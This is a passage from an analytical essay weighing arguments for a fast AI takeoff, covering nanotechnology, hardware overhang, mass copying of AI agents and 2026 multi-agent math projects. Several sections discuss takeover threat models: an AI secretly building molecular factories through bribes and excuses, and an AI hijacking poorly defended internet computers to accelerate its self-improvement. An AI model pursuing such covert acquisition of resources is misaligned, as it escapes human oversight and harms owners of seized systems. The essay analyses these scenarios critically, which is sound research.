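Lastly, the laboratories and the helper have to do their part on time and without raising an alarm.

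Most of these assumptions require the AI to be superhuman already. More than three decades after Drexler's book, human researchers have not built his factories, so an AI that could work out the science with hardly any experiments, and get it right almost at once, would have to be far better than the best of them. It would also need unusual social skill to keep outsiders cooperative and unsuspecting. Only the assumption that the machines are possible does not depend on the AI's intelligence.

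The week in the story begins when the fast mind first becomes able to solve protein folding, so most of the rise in intelligence has already happened. Yudkowsky discussed that rise earlier in the chapter and did not use the story to explain it. The story gives a reason to expect AI to change the world quickly only if the AI is already superhuman. Using it to show that AI would *become* superhuman quickly would be circular.

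*Total Nano Domination* describes a scenario in the opposite order, in which nanotechnology arrives first. Human minds scanned into computers, called brain emulations, run on molecular computers at 10,000 times human speed. In an hour, or about a year of their own time, they raise their speed to 100,000 times human speed. After another hour, or more than ten years to them, they reach a million times and start work on making themselves more intelligent.

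This takeoff would take hours, but Yudkowsky said he did not really believe in the world he was describing. He also said the scenario would not happen if emulations arrived before molecular computers, since the first emulations might then run at a hundredth of human speed. The chapter and the post cannot support each other, because the chapter starts with a superhuman mind that produces nanotechnology within a week, while the post assumes nanotechnology already exists and uses it to produce superhuman minds within hours. Someone who uses both still has to explain how either the first superhuman mind or the nanotechnology would arrive quickly.

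### Hanson on factories and trade

Hanson doubted that a small group or a single machine could supply itself with everything it needed. His *Dreams of Autarky* (1999) groups nanotechnology of this kind with space colonies and a takeoff inside one project, as visions of autarky, or economic self-sufficiency, in which some part of the economy hardly depends on the rest. He argued that the worldwide division of labor had made people rich and that they were unlikely to give it up.

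Hanson also thought that a self-contained molecular factory would need much more than control over atoms. It would have to manage its own quality control, waste and error recovery, which would require AI far more advanced than any that existed. An AI that was already superhuman might overcome this difficulty. But if Hanson was right, nanotechnology was unlikely to arrive before such AI and supply the computers for a fast takeoff.

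When Hanson reposted parts of the essay in 2008, Yudkowsky replied that anyone who performs an operation a trillion times has to automate it, as chip makers do with transistors. He added that machines built close to the level of physical law would behave more regularly than a factory floor with people moving around on it. He agreed, though, that automation would probably increase gradually, as it had in DNA sequencing. In *Total Nano Domination* he had similarly conceded that a self-copying machine might make 99% of its own parts and still need one expensive computer chip from outside, in which case the speed of copying would depend on how quickly that chip could be delivered.

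Hanson answered that automatic production need not be local, since different groups might each automate one stage and ship parts to one another. Yudkowsky pointed out that an ordinary computer does most of its own work instead of sending it to distant specialized hardware, even though that hardware is often faster and sending information costs almost nothing. He admitted that this did not prove anything about factories.

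Hanson returned to the subject on 2 December, the day Yudkowsky published *Hard Takeoff*. He wrote that people had generalized too much from the personal computer and expected all production to become small and local. Large plants can often process bulk materials more cheaply because their output grows with volume, while their cost grows roughly with surface area. A tank twice as long, wide and high holds eight times as much but costs only about four times as much, which roughly halves the cost per liter. Small plants have advantages too, such as quicker delivery and more variety, so Hanson did not claim that production would always be centralized. He also observed that manufacturers often do not know how they achieve their quality, which makes their work hard to automate or copy.

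In the comments on this post, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the week-long scenario. Hanson argued that the less local manufacturing was, the harder it would be for an AI to build what it needed without anyone noticing. Yudkowsky thought that even a "halfway transhuman social intelligence" would find suitable excuses or bribes. When Hanson said that taking over the world might require more than a few proteins ordered by mail, Yudkowsky replied that ribosomes, the structures in cells that assemble proteins, were already fairly general molecular factories.

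Hanson then remarked that this assumed an extreme intelligence. A week-old AI would have to know how to turn a few proteins into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's combined. The comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint contain no direct answer. His point is hard to answer because ribosomes show that molecular factories can exist, but not how a new mind would know what to do with them.

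### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky's position has changed little. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* accepts that an AI would have to spend some time on physical tests, but says the delay "probably would not be much hindrance to a superintelligence". It treats how long the technology would take to invent and whether it is possible as separate questions.

One of the supplement's own examples shows how long it can take to build something after calculating that it is possible. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the books ever written would fit into a cube a two-hundredth of an inch wide. The supplement rightly presents this as a success for reasoning from physics. But engineers took more than 60 years to make a two-terabyte memory card, and its storage element is still nearly five times as wide as Feynman's cube and holds only one fifty-seventh as much information.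 A superhuman designer might have been much quicker, but the calculation does not show how much quicker.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who read a draft of the 2025 book, objected to its nanotechnology step in a blog post also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As he describes the book's scenario, the AI copies itself across the internet and builds robot factories before it releases self-copying machines that consume the Earth's surface in hours or days. The hours or days cover only the final stage, after much ordinary construction. Aaronson wrote that a large part of him still felt "there must be practical bottlenecks that haven't been entirely accounted for here". He did not name the bottlenecks, so this is more a considered reaction than an argument. He has this doubt even though he has moved toward Yudkowsky's views since 2008 and wants governments to be more cautious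 about AI.

The best-known evidence on AI and laboratory time concerns protein folding, the problem that Yudkowsky's one-week scenario starts with. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can often predict in minutes a protein shape that could take months or years to find by experiment. Molecular factories have not followed in the several years since. This suggests that protein folding was not the main obstacle. Researchers still have to make parts that work together, and then test them. AlphaFold doesn't refute the 2008 story, though, because it is a specialized program and not a fast general mind, and because predicting the shape of a natural protein is easier than designing a new machine.

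A large saving on one step can also be a small saving on the whole project. Suppose that finding a protein's shape takes one year of a five-year drug project. If AI cuts that year to nothing, the project still takes four years, a speedup of only 1.25 times. AlphaFold is good evidence that computation can replace some laboratory work, but we can't infer *s* from it for a project as large and unfamiliar as molecular nanotechnology.

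Even researchers who expect AI to transform technology quickly may expect it to take years. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If "a few" means four, that is a 25-fold speedup, which is possible under the formula only if no more than 4% of the work continues at its old pace. Fitting the same century into three days would take a speedup of about 12,000-fold, and less than a hundredth of a percent of the work could continue at its old pace.

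## Computing power waiting to be used

An AI would not have to wait for new chip factories if the world already had more computing power than the AI needed. If hardware was as far ahead of AI theory as Yudkowsky thought, the first intelligent program would run on machines far more powerful than it required, and AI ability would jump as soon as it started. Writers on AI call this surplus a hardware overhang. Salamon (2011), a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Singularity Institute, counted it among the reasons to expect fairly rapid progress after the first human-level AI. Her argument applied if software was the bottleneck, as she said most AI researchers suspected.

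The surplus could take three forms. A single machine might be much more powerful than the program needs, so the program could immediately run at many times human speed. The AI's owners might be able to buy or rent more machines. Or the chips might be able to run long chains of successive steps that programmers did not yet know how to use for thinking. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky called this unused serial speed "a subtler sort of hardware overhang", and the same doubts apply to it as to electronic speed in general. The first two forms would help even without a new theory of thinking, provided the AI already works and can use the extra power.

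### Hardware in place of understanding

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky preferred to ask how much researchers must understand to build AI, and objected to the usual question of how much hardware it requires. He thought less understanding is needed as hardware improves, because brute force can replace some insight. Natural selection is the extreme case, since it produced human intelligence through vast trial and error and no understanding. Yudkowsky also thought the raw materials for AI were already everywhere. He compared this to a world in which cars and ships ran on subcritical masses of enriched uranium before anyone had thought of the chain reaction.

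The idea that hardware can replace understanding does not fit well with the idea that a large surplus of computing power will be waiting for the first capable AI. If hardware can replace understanding, somebody will build that AI as soon as the biggest machines can make up for what researchers don't know. Its software will be wasteful and will need the whole machine, so there will be no computing power to spare when it first works. A large surplus can build up only if AI needs some insight that no realistic amount of hardware can replace. Yudkowsky seemed to believe that it does, since he remarked that a moon-sized computer would not make Cyc dangerous.

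A project that had used up its own machines could still buy more. In one of the chapter's examples, somebody builds a promising prototype, the demonstration attracts another $100 million in venture capital, and the money buys a thousand times as much supercomputing power. At constant prices, the prototype must have run on about $100,000 worth of hardware. The larger system requires no new discoveries, so the jump could take only as long as delivering and installing the hardware. Yudkowsky doubted that a thousand times the hardware would produce anything like a thousand times the intelligence, but he added that "mere doubt is not reliable" when nobody can do the calculation.

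### What more computing power buys

Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff*, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, describes an AI that is improving itself, but so slowly that it would need another fifty years to make the changes it already has in mind. It then gets much more computing power, perhaps by renting it. Yudkowsky guessed that 10,000 times the power might make it improve itself only ten times as fast, which he thought was "still quite a speedup".

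Suppose that *c* times the computing power makes the work go *c*^*a* times as fast. Yudkowsky's guess of a tenfold speedup from 10,000 times the computing power then implies that *a* is one quarter, since 10,000^(1/4) = 10, and the fifty years shrink to five. The table shows how much the time depends on *a*.

| Exponent (*a*) | Speedup from 10,000 times the power | Time for the fifty years of changes |
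|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 10 | 5 years |
| 1/2 | 100 | 6 months |
| 3/4 | 1,000 | 18 days |
| 1 | 10,000 | just under 2 days |

To finish in three days, the AI would need its speed to rise almost in proportion to its computing power, with an exponent of about 0.95. With an exponent of one quarter, it would need more than 10^15 times the computing power, and the thousandfold purchase in the venture-capital example would make it only 5.6 times as fast.

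The guess of one quarter came from a discussion of chess. Michael Vassar, a commenter on the blog, had observed that people seem to gain chess rank in proportion to the time they spend studying, while a search program usually needs exponentially more computing for the same gains. Yudkowsky explained the difference by saying that Deep Blue searched raw moves, whereas Kasparov searched the regularities of the game. He supposed that a self-improving AI would be somewhere in between. But the comparison gives no reason to choose one quarter over one tenth or one half, and chess rank does not measure how fast a program can redesign itself.

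Yudkowsky's other evidence was the human brain, which is three times as large as that of a typical primate of our size. The prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning, is six times as large. If intelligence rose only with the logarithm of computing power, such modest enlargements should have made little difference. He inferred that returns need not be that poor if the software uses extra power at least as well as natural selection did. He compared the human brain's growth over five million years with an AI expanding onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes.

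The proviso about software greatly weakens the comparison. Over those five million years, selection also rewired the brain, and nobody knows how much of the gain in intelligence came from size. Yudkowsky thought that software improvements almost certainly dominated. He suggested that our brains may have grown because better software made a larger brain worth having, in which case size was partly a result of the improvement. An AI that spreads onto new machines in five minutes has had no time for such a redesign. The comparison also can't be used to estimate an exponent, because nobody has quantified how much more intelligent a person is than a chimpanzee.

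Yudkowsky also gave a reply that would hold even if the exponent were low. He argued that more computing power makes every later improvement to the software count for more. He compared this with adding uranium to a pile until each fission causes, on average, at least one more. An AI that was barely improving might pass a similar threshold of criticality and then accelerate without any more hardware. He limited the claim to an AI that is already improving itself, and excluded one that is "just stupid". In this version, the extra hardware only starts the process, and its speed has to come from self-improvement.

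### Software last, and all at once

A surplus exists only if the hardware arrives before the software. In the 1990s, forecasters estimated the brain's computing power to predict when the hardware would arrive. *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, a 1995 essay by Hans Moravec, put it at ten thousand of the day's supercomputers or a million personal computers. Moravec noted that machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, a rate at which a personal computer would match the brain in forty years. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected cheap machines to have the necessary power sooner, in the 2020s.

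*How Long Before Superintelligence?* pointed out that raising the estimate of the brain's power tenfold would delay the latest date for hardware to match it by only three to five years. An error of that size matters little when forecasting the hardware's arrival but much more when estimating the overhang, because a machine that seems to have ten times the power it needs may have none to spare.

Yudkowsky distrusted this kind of forecasting. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another of his 2008 posts, he dismissed Moore's law, the regular doubling of what chips can do, as a red herring for predicting when AI will arrive. Moravec argued in his 1998 paper that AI performance tends to improve at the same pace as researchers get faster hardware. If so, no large overhang of unused computing power builds up.

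In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg considered the argument that cheap hardware as powerful as a brain would probably lead to the right software within two decades, and so to human-level AI before 2060. Sandberg summarized their reasoning in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. This suggested to them that progress in AI was limited by the need for rare ideas and for experiments that researchers have to do one after another. Adding people would not help much, since 10,000 people working for one year probably can't achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten.

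If hardware holds AI back, the first human-level AI will run on nearly the largest system its builders can afford. They will have little computing power left for more copies or a bigger version, so an intelligence explosion could at first grow only as fast as the supply of hardware. If software holds AI back, hardware will keep improving after it is powerful enough to run a human-level AI. With computing power doubling every two years, a program completed two years after that point could run on hardware with twice the power it needs, and one completed twenty years after could have about a thousand times what it needs. Sandberg concluded that an early takeoff would be softer and a late one sharper, and that it was hard to argue coherently for one that is both late and smooth.

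Faster progress in AI software might therefore reduce the danger by using up hardware as it appears. Sandberg considered trying to remove the software limits early, but thought it would be very hard. He also mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law, but questioned whether anyone would want to.

Ability would jump only if the software also arrived suddenly. Suppose that an efficient human-level program would need only a thousandth of the largest machine's computing power, and that programs get twice as efficient every year. About ten years before researchers had that program, they would have one a thousand times less efficient that could reach human level by using the whole machine. That earlier program would leave no spare computing power to cause a jump, and ability would rise with each year's better software. A sudden jump requires a long period in which half-right programs gain almost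 nothing from extra computing power, followed by a discovery that lets a program use nearly all of it.

The hardware overhang argument supports an extremely fast takeoff only if computers are already powerful enough when the necessary software is written. In the 2000s this was plausible, because computers had improved enormously while progress in AI had been disappointing for decades. But the same record could equally mean that computers were still too weak, and nobody could tell which explanation was right until the software existed.

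### The machines of 2026

According to the research group Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power used to train frontier language models (the most capable of their time) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. Yudkowsky's guess used the same factor, but this growth took years, and the cost of training rose about 3.5-fold annually. We can't work out an exponent from the results because software improved over the same period.

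Developers who train a model on some of the largest clusters in existence have no vastly larger machine to move it to afterward. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a world total from January of more than 15 million. Dividing 15 million by each developer's figure gives a rough ceiling on what that developer could have gained by acquiring every AI chip in the world.

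| Developer | Computing power used, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Multiple if it had 15 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 9 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 13 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 15 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 24 |

Even this impossible purchase would have given OpenAI only about nine times the computing power it had. At an exponent of one quarter, that would produce a 1.7-fold speedup. The estimates are uncertain, and Google DeepMind's figure could be from about 1 million to 2.5 million, but errors of that size would not raise the increase from ninefold to a thousandfold. The totals also leave out ordinary computers, which are numerous but poorly suited to running large models.

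A small company with a better idea would have more room to grow. With 1,000 chips, it could expand a thousandfold and still hold less than a tenth of the world's supply, but the expansion would be extremely expensive. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the $100 million in Yudkowsky's example would have covered about one day of that spending.

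Most of these chips are also already in use. In 2025 OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving customers, according to Epoch AI, so it could have about doubled its research computing by shutting down its products. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, so they could expand quickly if suppliers had spare chips. But Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page updated in November 2026, describes demand as still exceeding supply.

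Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a given model grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. The demand figure comes from rough proxies, such as the amount of text Google's systems process. By these estimates, the newest Nvidia chips alone could have met all of the world's demand at the end of 2025 if requests were fairly short. So there was probably some spare capacity then, but much less than if computing power had built up for twenty years before the software to use it arrived.

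New hardware takes far longer than days to arrive. According to Epoch AI, a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. If an AI's growth were limited to that pace, ten doublings would take seven and a half years. The computing power used for frontier training has been doubling every 5.2 months, but even at that rate ten doublings would take more than four years. This is close to what Sandberg expected of a takeoff limited by hardware.

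### The surplus that training leaves

Even when hardware and software advance together, one large surplus of computing power remains, because training a model takes much more computing than running one copy of it. Training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as running does, and developers train on an enormous number of tokens. Suppose a cluster trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days. With the same amount of arithmetic, it could produce 90 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or about ten million a second. That is enough to run about 200,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each.

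A real cluster would manage fewer. As Epoch AI explains, a model that writes one token at a time spends much of its time moving data out of memory, so memory speed often sets the limit. Still, the cluster's owner can use the surplus as soon as training ends, without buying anything.

Across the whole industry the numbers are much larger. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated that the chips produced over two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) using the most capable models of the time, or billions using cheaper models. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, so counting chips alone understates the growth.

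The overhang argument that has held up best in the 2020s is that spare computing power could run more AI workers of the same ability. In *Hard Takeoff*, the extra power instead makes a single mind better. Additional workers speed up a takeoff only as far as having more of them can substitute for greater ability.

### Better programs for the same chips

Software has also been getting more out of existing hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that no other transformative technology has become cheaper so quickly. Better chips account for only a small part of the fall in cost, since AI chip performance per dollar has been rising by about 49% a year. Smaller and better-designed models probably account for most of the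 rest, although competition can also lower prices.

In hindsight, the chips of any recent year could have run much better programs than the ones people had. Yudkowsky was right that hardware can have much unused potential, but researchers have been putting it to use year by year. At a ninefold saving each year, a thousandfold saving takes a little over three years. Even if the 900-fold rate could last, the same saving would take about a year.

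To get a thousandfold saving in three days, researchers would have to find such improvements at least a hundred times faster than they have so far. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers whether AI systems could do this once they had taken over AI research from people. They might find better architectures, training methods and data, and so become far more capable on existing chips, without waiting for new ones to be made. This modern version of the argument requires AI that can already do the research, but it doesn't require idle machines, because even a chip in constant use may be running an inefficient program.

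Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out one of the strongest objections, that finding better software itself takes a great deal of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to research and experiments, and the rest to final training runs. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have to share it among their experiments, so they could not improve software hundreds of times faster unless they learned far more from each experiment or ran much smaller ones.

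## Copying an AI and running many at once

Spare computing power can run more copies of a working mind even if it cannot improve that mind. Bostrom listed copying among the ways superintelligence would differ from other technologies. He wrote that, leaving hardware aside, another copy of an artificial mind or of a human mind scanned into a computer costs almost nothing once the first exists, so such minds could quickly become very numerous.

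### From one success to a workforce

Raising and training a human expert takes decades and has to be repeated for every person, but a developer can train an AI once and then copy it. If each of the 1.6 trillion parameters in DeepSeek's model takes up one byte, a 100-gigabit-per-second data-center link can copy the model in a little over two minutes. If every machine with a copy passes one on in each round, there will be 16,384 copies after 14 rounds, which take about half an hour. Each copy starts with everything the original learned in training.

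To argue from copying an AI to a takeoff lasting days, one must also assume that the original can do the work of a good AI researcher, that machines are ready to run the copies, and that thousands of copies get through research far faster than one. Bostrom mentioned copying and sudden emergence separately and did not make this argument. He added that concentrating the computing power in a single super-intellect might be more efficient.

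His definition of superintelligence also excludes large groups. He wrote that corporations and the scientific community do not qualify, because they are not integrated enough to count as intellects and are worse than single people at many things. By that standard, ten thousand copies of a human-level AI would not be a superintelligence and would still have to build one.

### Shulman and Hanson on copied brains

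The most detailed discussion of copying in the 2008 debate was about brain emulations. In a post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson imagined several projects racing to produce the first working emulation. He could not see how the leader would be much more than a year ahead. The projects would then look for cheaper ways to run emulations, finding large savings at first and much smaller ones later, and would sell copies once these cost less than human workers. Hanson expected the economy to settle into faster growth, without any one project taking over the world.

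Shulman replied that copying would change who did the research. A project that could once hire from a pool of thousands of experts could now run millions of copies of its best people, all starting with the same aims. Once an emulated engineer cost less to run than a human engineer's salary, hardware rather than the supply of experts would limit progress. A government could provide that hardware immediately by handing over its country's server farms.

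He also asked Hanson to imagine studying for a hundred years in eight hours, then splitting into a million copies that each ran at a thousand times human speed. He asked whether this group could really fail to build a superhuman AI within a month. It seems obvious that they would succeed, since the month would contain about 83 million years of work, but the example assumes most of what makes the result fast. A million minds at a thousand times human speed need as much computing power as a billion at ordinary speed, and studying for a hundred years in eight hours requires running at about 110,000 times human speed.

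Shulman put the reasoning into a small model. Let *s* be the stock of knowledge, measured in the researcher-years already spent on improving emulations. Let *h* be the amount of hardware, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

ds/dt = h · e(s).

Research adds to knowledge, *s*, which raises *e*, and a higher *e* means more researchers at work. Shulman wrote that steady doubling requires a very specific relation between *e* and *s*, and that ten times the hardware needed for it would bring an "immediate explosion" of better software.

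The equation supports a weaker claim, that ten times the hardware produces the same series of improvements in a tenth of the time, because *h* only multiplies the right-hand side. If the improvements run out at some level of efficiency, more hardware only gets the AI to that level sooner. Fitting ten years of improvement into three days would take about 1,200 times the hardware. Even this weaker claim assumes that a million researchers working for one year achieve as much as one researcher working for a million years.

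Hanson objected that a firm that uses its copies for research gives up the money it could earn by renting them out, so their work is not free even if copying is. Yudkowsky answered that the leading firm would get its emulations "wholesale instead of retail", and that this advantage would keep growing. Hanson replied that if buying from oneself were such a great advantage, firms would form large cooperatives to get it, but conglomerates are usually less efficient than smaller firms. This dispute is mainly about whether one firm would pull ahead. If every firm had cheap emulations, research could still speed up everywhere.

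The economist James Miller, who also wrote for the debate, suggested that the first emulation might need billions of dollars' worth of hardware and still think at a tenth of human speed. In his example, a group rents about $3 billion worth of machines for a thousand hours. Running ten thousand copies at once would require $30 trillion worth of machines. In that case, few copies could run until hardware became cheaper, and Miller expected the world to see mass copying coming years in advance.

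### Four chimpanzees and one human

Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Shulman in this exchange, but he did not think copying people would amount to an intelligence explosion. He called Hanson's scenario "more of the same but faster". In *Hard Takeoff*, published ten days after Shulman's post, he put much more weight on giving a single mind more hardware than on copying it.

He wrote that a human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees do not equal one human, and sixty squirrels do not equal one chimpanzee. Only a foolish boss would replace a programmer who has ten years of experience with ten who have one year each. A thousand scientists who have read a field's papers between them must explain their findings to one another in words, which carry little information, whereas one enormous mind that had read all the papers could connect their contents directly.

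Yudkowsky suggested that if separate brains were more efficient, evolution would have given humans four chimpanzee heads that argued with one another. As one reader pointed out, evolution had no smooth path to a four-headed ape, so the lack of one is very weak evidence that separate brains are less efficient. Yudkowsky also complained that people who praise groups had never compared a hundred humans with one mind whose brain was fifty times human size, which is true, but he had never seen that comparison either.

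The chimpanzees are good evidence that numbers cannot make up for a missing ability. They are weaker evidence about copies of an AI that can already do research, since human researchers achieve more in large numbers than alone. Yudkowsky acknowledged in the same post that agriculture changed history by supporting more people, without making anyone's brain larger. The comparison is strongest late in a takeoff. If a superintelligence is to us as we are to chimpanzees, no number of human-level copies could do its thinking, although they might be able to design it.

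### Why output rises more slowly than headcount

Some of the loss comes from duplicated effort. Suppose a problem has 1,000 promising approaches and each copy picks one at random. A thousand copies will try about 632 of them, because many pick the same ones. Ten thousand copies will try practically all 1,000, so ten times as many copies try only about 1.6 times as many approaches. Identical copies may do worse, since they are likely to favor the same approaches. A shared list of tasks can prevent much of the waste, but the copies then have to spend time updating it.

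Other work cannot be divided because each step depends on the one before. Amdahl's law therefore limits the gains from extra workers as well as from extra speed.

Copies also share blind spots. If a reviewer misses one error in five, three independent reviewers will all miss the same error less than 1% of the time, but three copies that fail for the same reason will all miss it 20% of the time, as often as one reviewer alone. Yudkowsky raised a more alarming possibility, that the emulations in Hanson's scenario could seem nice at first and end up "all slowly going insane in the same way". Shulman's argument relied on this sameness, because he thought copies with identical aims would cooperate unusually well. Hanson doubted that they would, pointing to fights between twins.

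### Ten thousand copies

A simple model of these losses is that *N* copies produce *N*^*p* times as much as one copy, where *p* is between 0 and 1. If *p* is 1, twice as many copies produce twice as much. Hanson has since written that measured research progress looks more like the square root of the number of researchers, which is a *p* of 0.5.

The table takes a project that would keep one copy busy for 100 years.

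| *p* | Output of 10,000 copies, compared with one | Time they need for the project | Copies needed to finish in three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 1 year | 148 million |
| 0.8 | about 1,585 | 23 days | about 128,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | just under 4 days | about 12,000 |

Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 makes the same workforce almost 16 times as productive. Nobody has a reliable value of *p* for AI research, and it probably varies from task to task.

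The gain from copying an AI also depends on how many researchers the field already has. If it has 10,000 people of similar ability, 10,000 copies only double its workforce, which raises output 1.4-fold at a *p* of 0.5 and 1.7-fold at 0.8.

When *p* is below 1, using hardware to run copies faster increases output more than using it to run more copies. At a *p* of 0.5, enough hardware for 10,000 copies at ordinary speed yields 100 times the output of one copy. If the same hardware could run 100 copies at 100 times the speed, it would yield 1,000 times the output. This supports Bostrom's remark about concentrating resources and part of Yudkowsky's preference for a single mind. But developers cannot yet trade copies for speed on anything near that scale. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. Beyond that,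 the practical way to use thousands of machines is to run many agents.

### Large teams of agents in 2026

In 2026, AI companies used teams like these on major problems in mathematics, including one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down had been an open question for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). OpenAI's agents proved that it can. They reached their solution about 88 hours after the first agent started, according to a company account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

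Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI used a team of roughly 10,000 agents, at a cost of millions of dollars. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. OpenAI started the effort after hearing rumors that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved. Axios also reports a dispute over credit for the result.

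Anthropic used agents to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that people had already found, rewriting it so that a computer can check it. In September, the company published the result, the first complete formal proof of the theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its model worked "largely autonomously" for 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, writes that a researcher directed dozens of agents.

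Anthropic later repeated the Fermat project with 1,000 agents and a newer model. It took 28.7 hours.

| Project | Agents | Time | Human part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, new proof | about 10,000 | 88 hours | OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents |
| Fermat, known proof | dozens | 11 days | A researcher gave direction |
| Fermat, repeated | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | Staff supplied 60 statements and 47 proved lemmas, but gave no direction during the run |

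These results are strong evidence that many agents can do in days what would take people years. When Anthropic's agents finished formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, a community project to formalize it had been under way since 2024. The comparison is not exact, because the agents followed an exposition from 1995, while the community project's leader explained in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he was formalizing a more modern proof. Even so, the agents wrote 13 million lines of code in only 11 days.

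It is harder to tell how much of the speed came from running many agents at once. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours is about 100 years of agent time. One agent might have needed all 100 years if *p* was 1, about 16 years if it was 0.8, or only one year if it was 0.5. We can't tell these cases apart without knowing how long a single agent would take on the same problem. OpenAI also set agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and several others, so 88 hours is not an average over everything it tried.

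The two Fermat runs seem to be a better comparison. If "dozens" meant 50, the second team was 20 times as large and about nine times as fast, which gives a *p* of roughly 0.74. But the second team also had a better model, different tools and 47 lemmas left over from the first run, which could explain most of the gain.

The runs show how coordination can fail. According to Martin, early attempts at the Fermat proof broke down because agents lost track of the project's state. Anthropic solved this with a platform that recorded which statements still needed proofs. For the larger team, it used a shared database in which agents claimed tasks and left notes. It also had to give each agent a separate virtual machine, because when 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart for lack of memory, disk space or processing power.

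Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with clear requests and results, but have trouble when they must deal with one another as long-lived equals and nobody is in charge.

Formal mathematics suits the first way of working almost perfectly. A long proof can be split into lemmas with exact statements, and one agent can use another's lemma without reading its proof. The computer catches any faulty step, so even if all the agents share a blind spot, they can't get a wrong proof accepted, though they may fail to find a correct one. Some tests in AI research are also scored automatically, but finding out whether a new design is better may take a long training run, and the experiments need the same chips that run the copies.

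These teams also did not improve the models they ran on. The agents that solved Navier–Stokes were no better at designing AI after the 88 hours than before. To contribute to a takeoff, a team would have to produce a more capable model, which would then do the next round of work.

### A conditional reason

Copying is a real advantage of software over human experts, whether or not a fast takeoff is likely. It is a reason to expect a takeoff lasting days only if an AI can already do the research, there is enough hardware to run the copies, and the work divides well enough for thousands of them to be useful.

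Even then, most of the gain comes at once. After the copies fill the available machines, their number can grow only as fast as new chips arrive or programs become more efficient. At a *p* of 0.8, going from one copy to 10,000 multiplies the pace of research by about 1,585, but any further acceleration has to come from what the copies discover.

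## Absorbing the internet: its computers and its text

Once an AI's copies have filled its own machines, the internet is an obvious place to find more computers. It also holds much of what people have written down. "Absorbing the internet" can mean gaining the computers or the knowledge, and the arguments for each are separate and have different weaknesses.

### "Eating the Internet"

*Hard Takeoff* describes an AI that runs on a cluster of a thousand processors and improves so slowly that its planned changes would take another fifty years. To speed up, it finds flaws in the software that runs ordinary computers and network equipment, and takes over "all the poorly defended computers on the Internet". This gives it far more hardware to run the same algorithms. Yudkowsky thought this alone could take the AI from a near standstill to runaway growth.

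He also suggested a lawful route. The AI might find a service with practically unlimited demand, rent a huge amount of computing power, and pay for all of it by using only half to provide the service. Each hour of computing spent on the service would then have to earn enough to rent two hours.

The version with stolen machines makes four assumptions:

- The AI becomes good at breaking into computers before it is brilliant in general.
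- Its software runs well on scattered machines joined by slow links.
- Nobody takes the machines back in time.
- The extra hardware makes it improve itself much faster.

Renting machines in a data center avoids the first three, but it requires money and a supplier with spare chips, which are scarce in 2026.

Yudkowsky's own guess about returns implies that the extra hardware would only cut the fifty years to five. Anything faster would require the hardware to push the AI past criticality.

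### The plan to run an AI across the internet

In the earlier *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) listed spreading into the internet among the things a seed AI could do once it understood its own architecture. The extra machines are a result of the breakthrough in that paper, whereas in his 2008 writing they help cause it.

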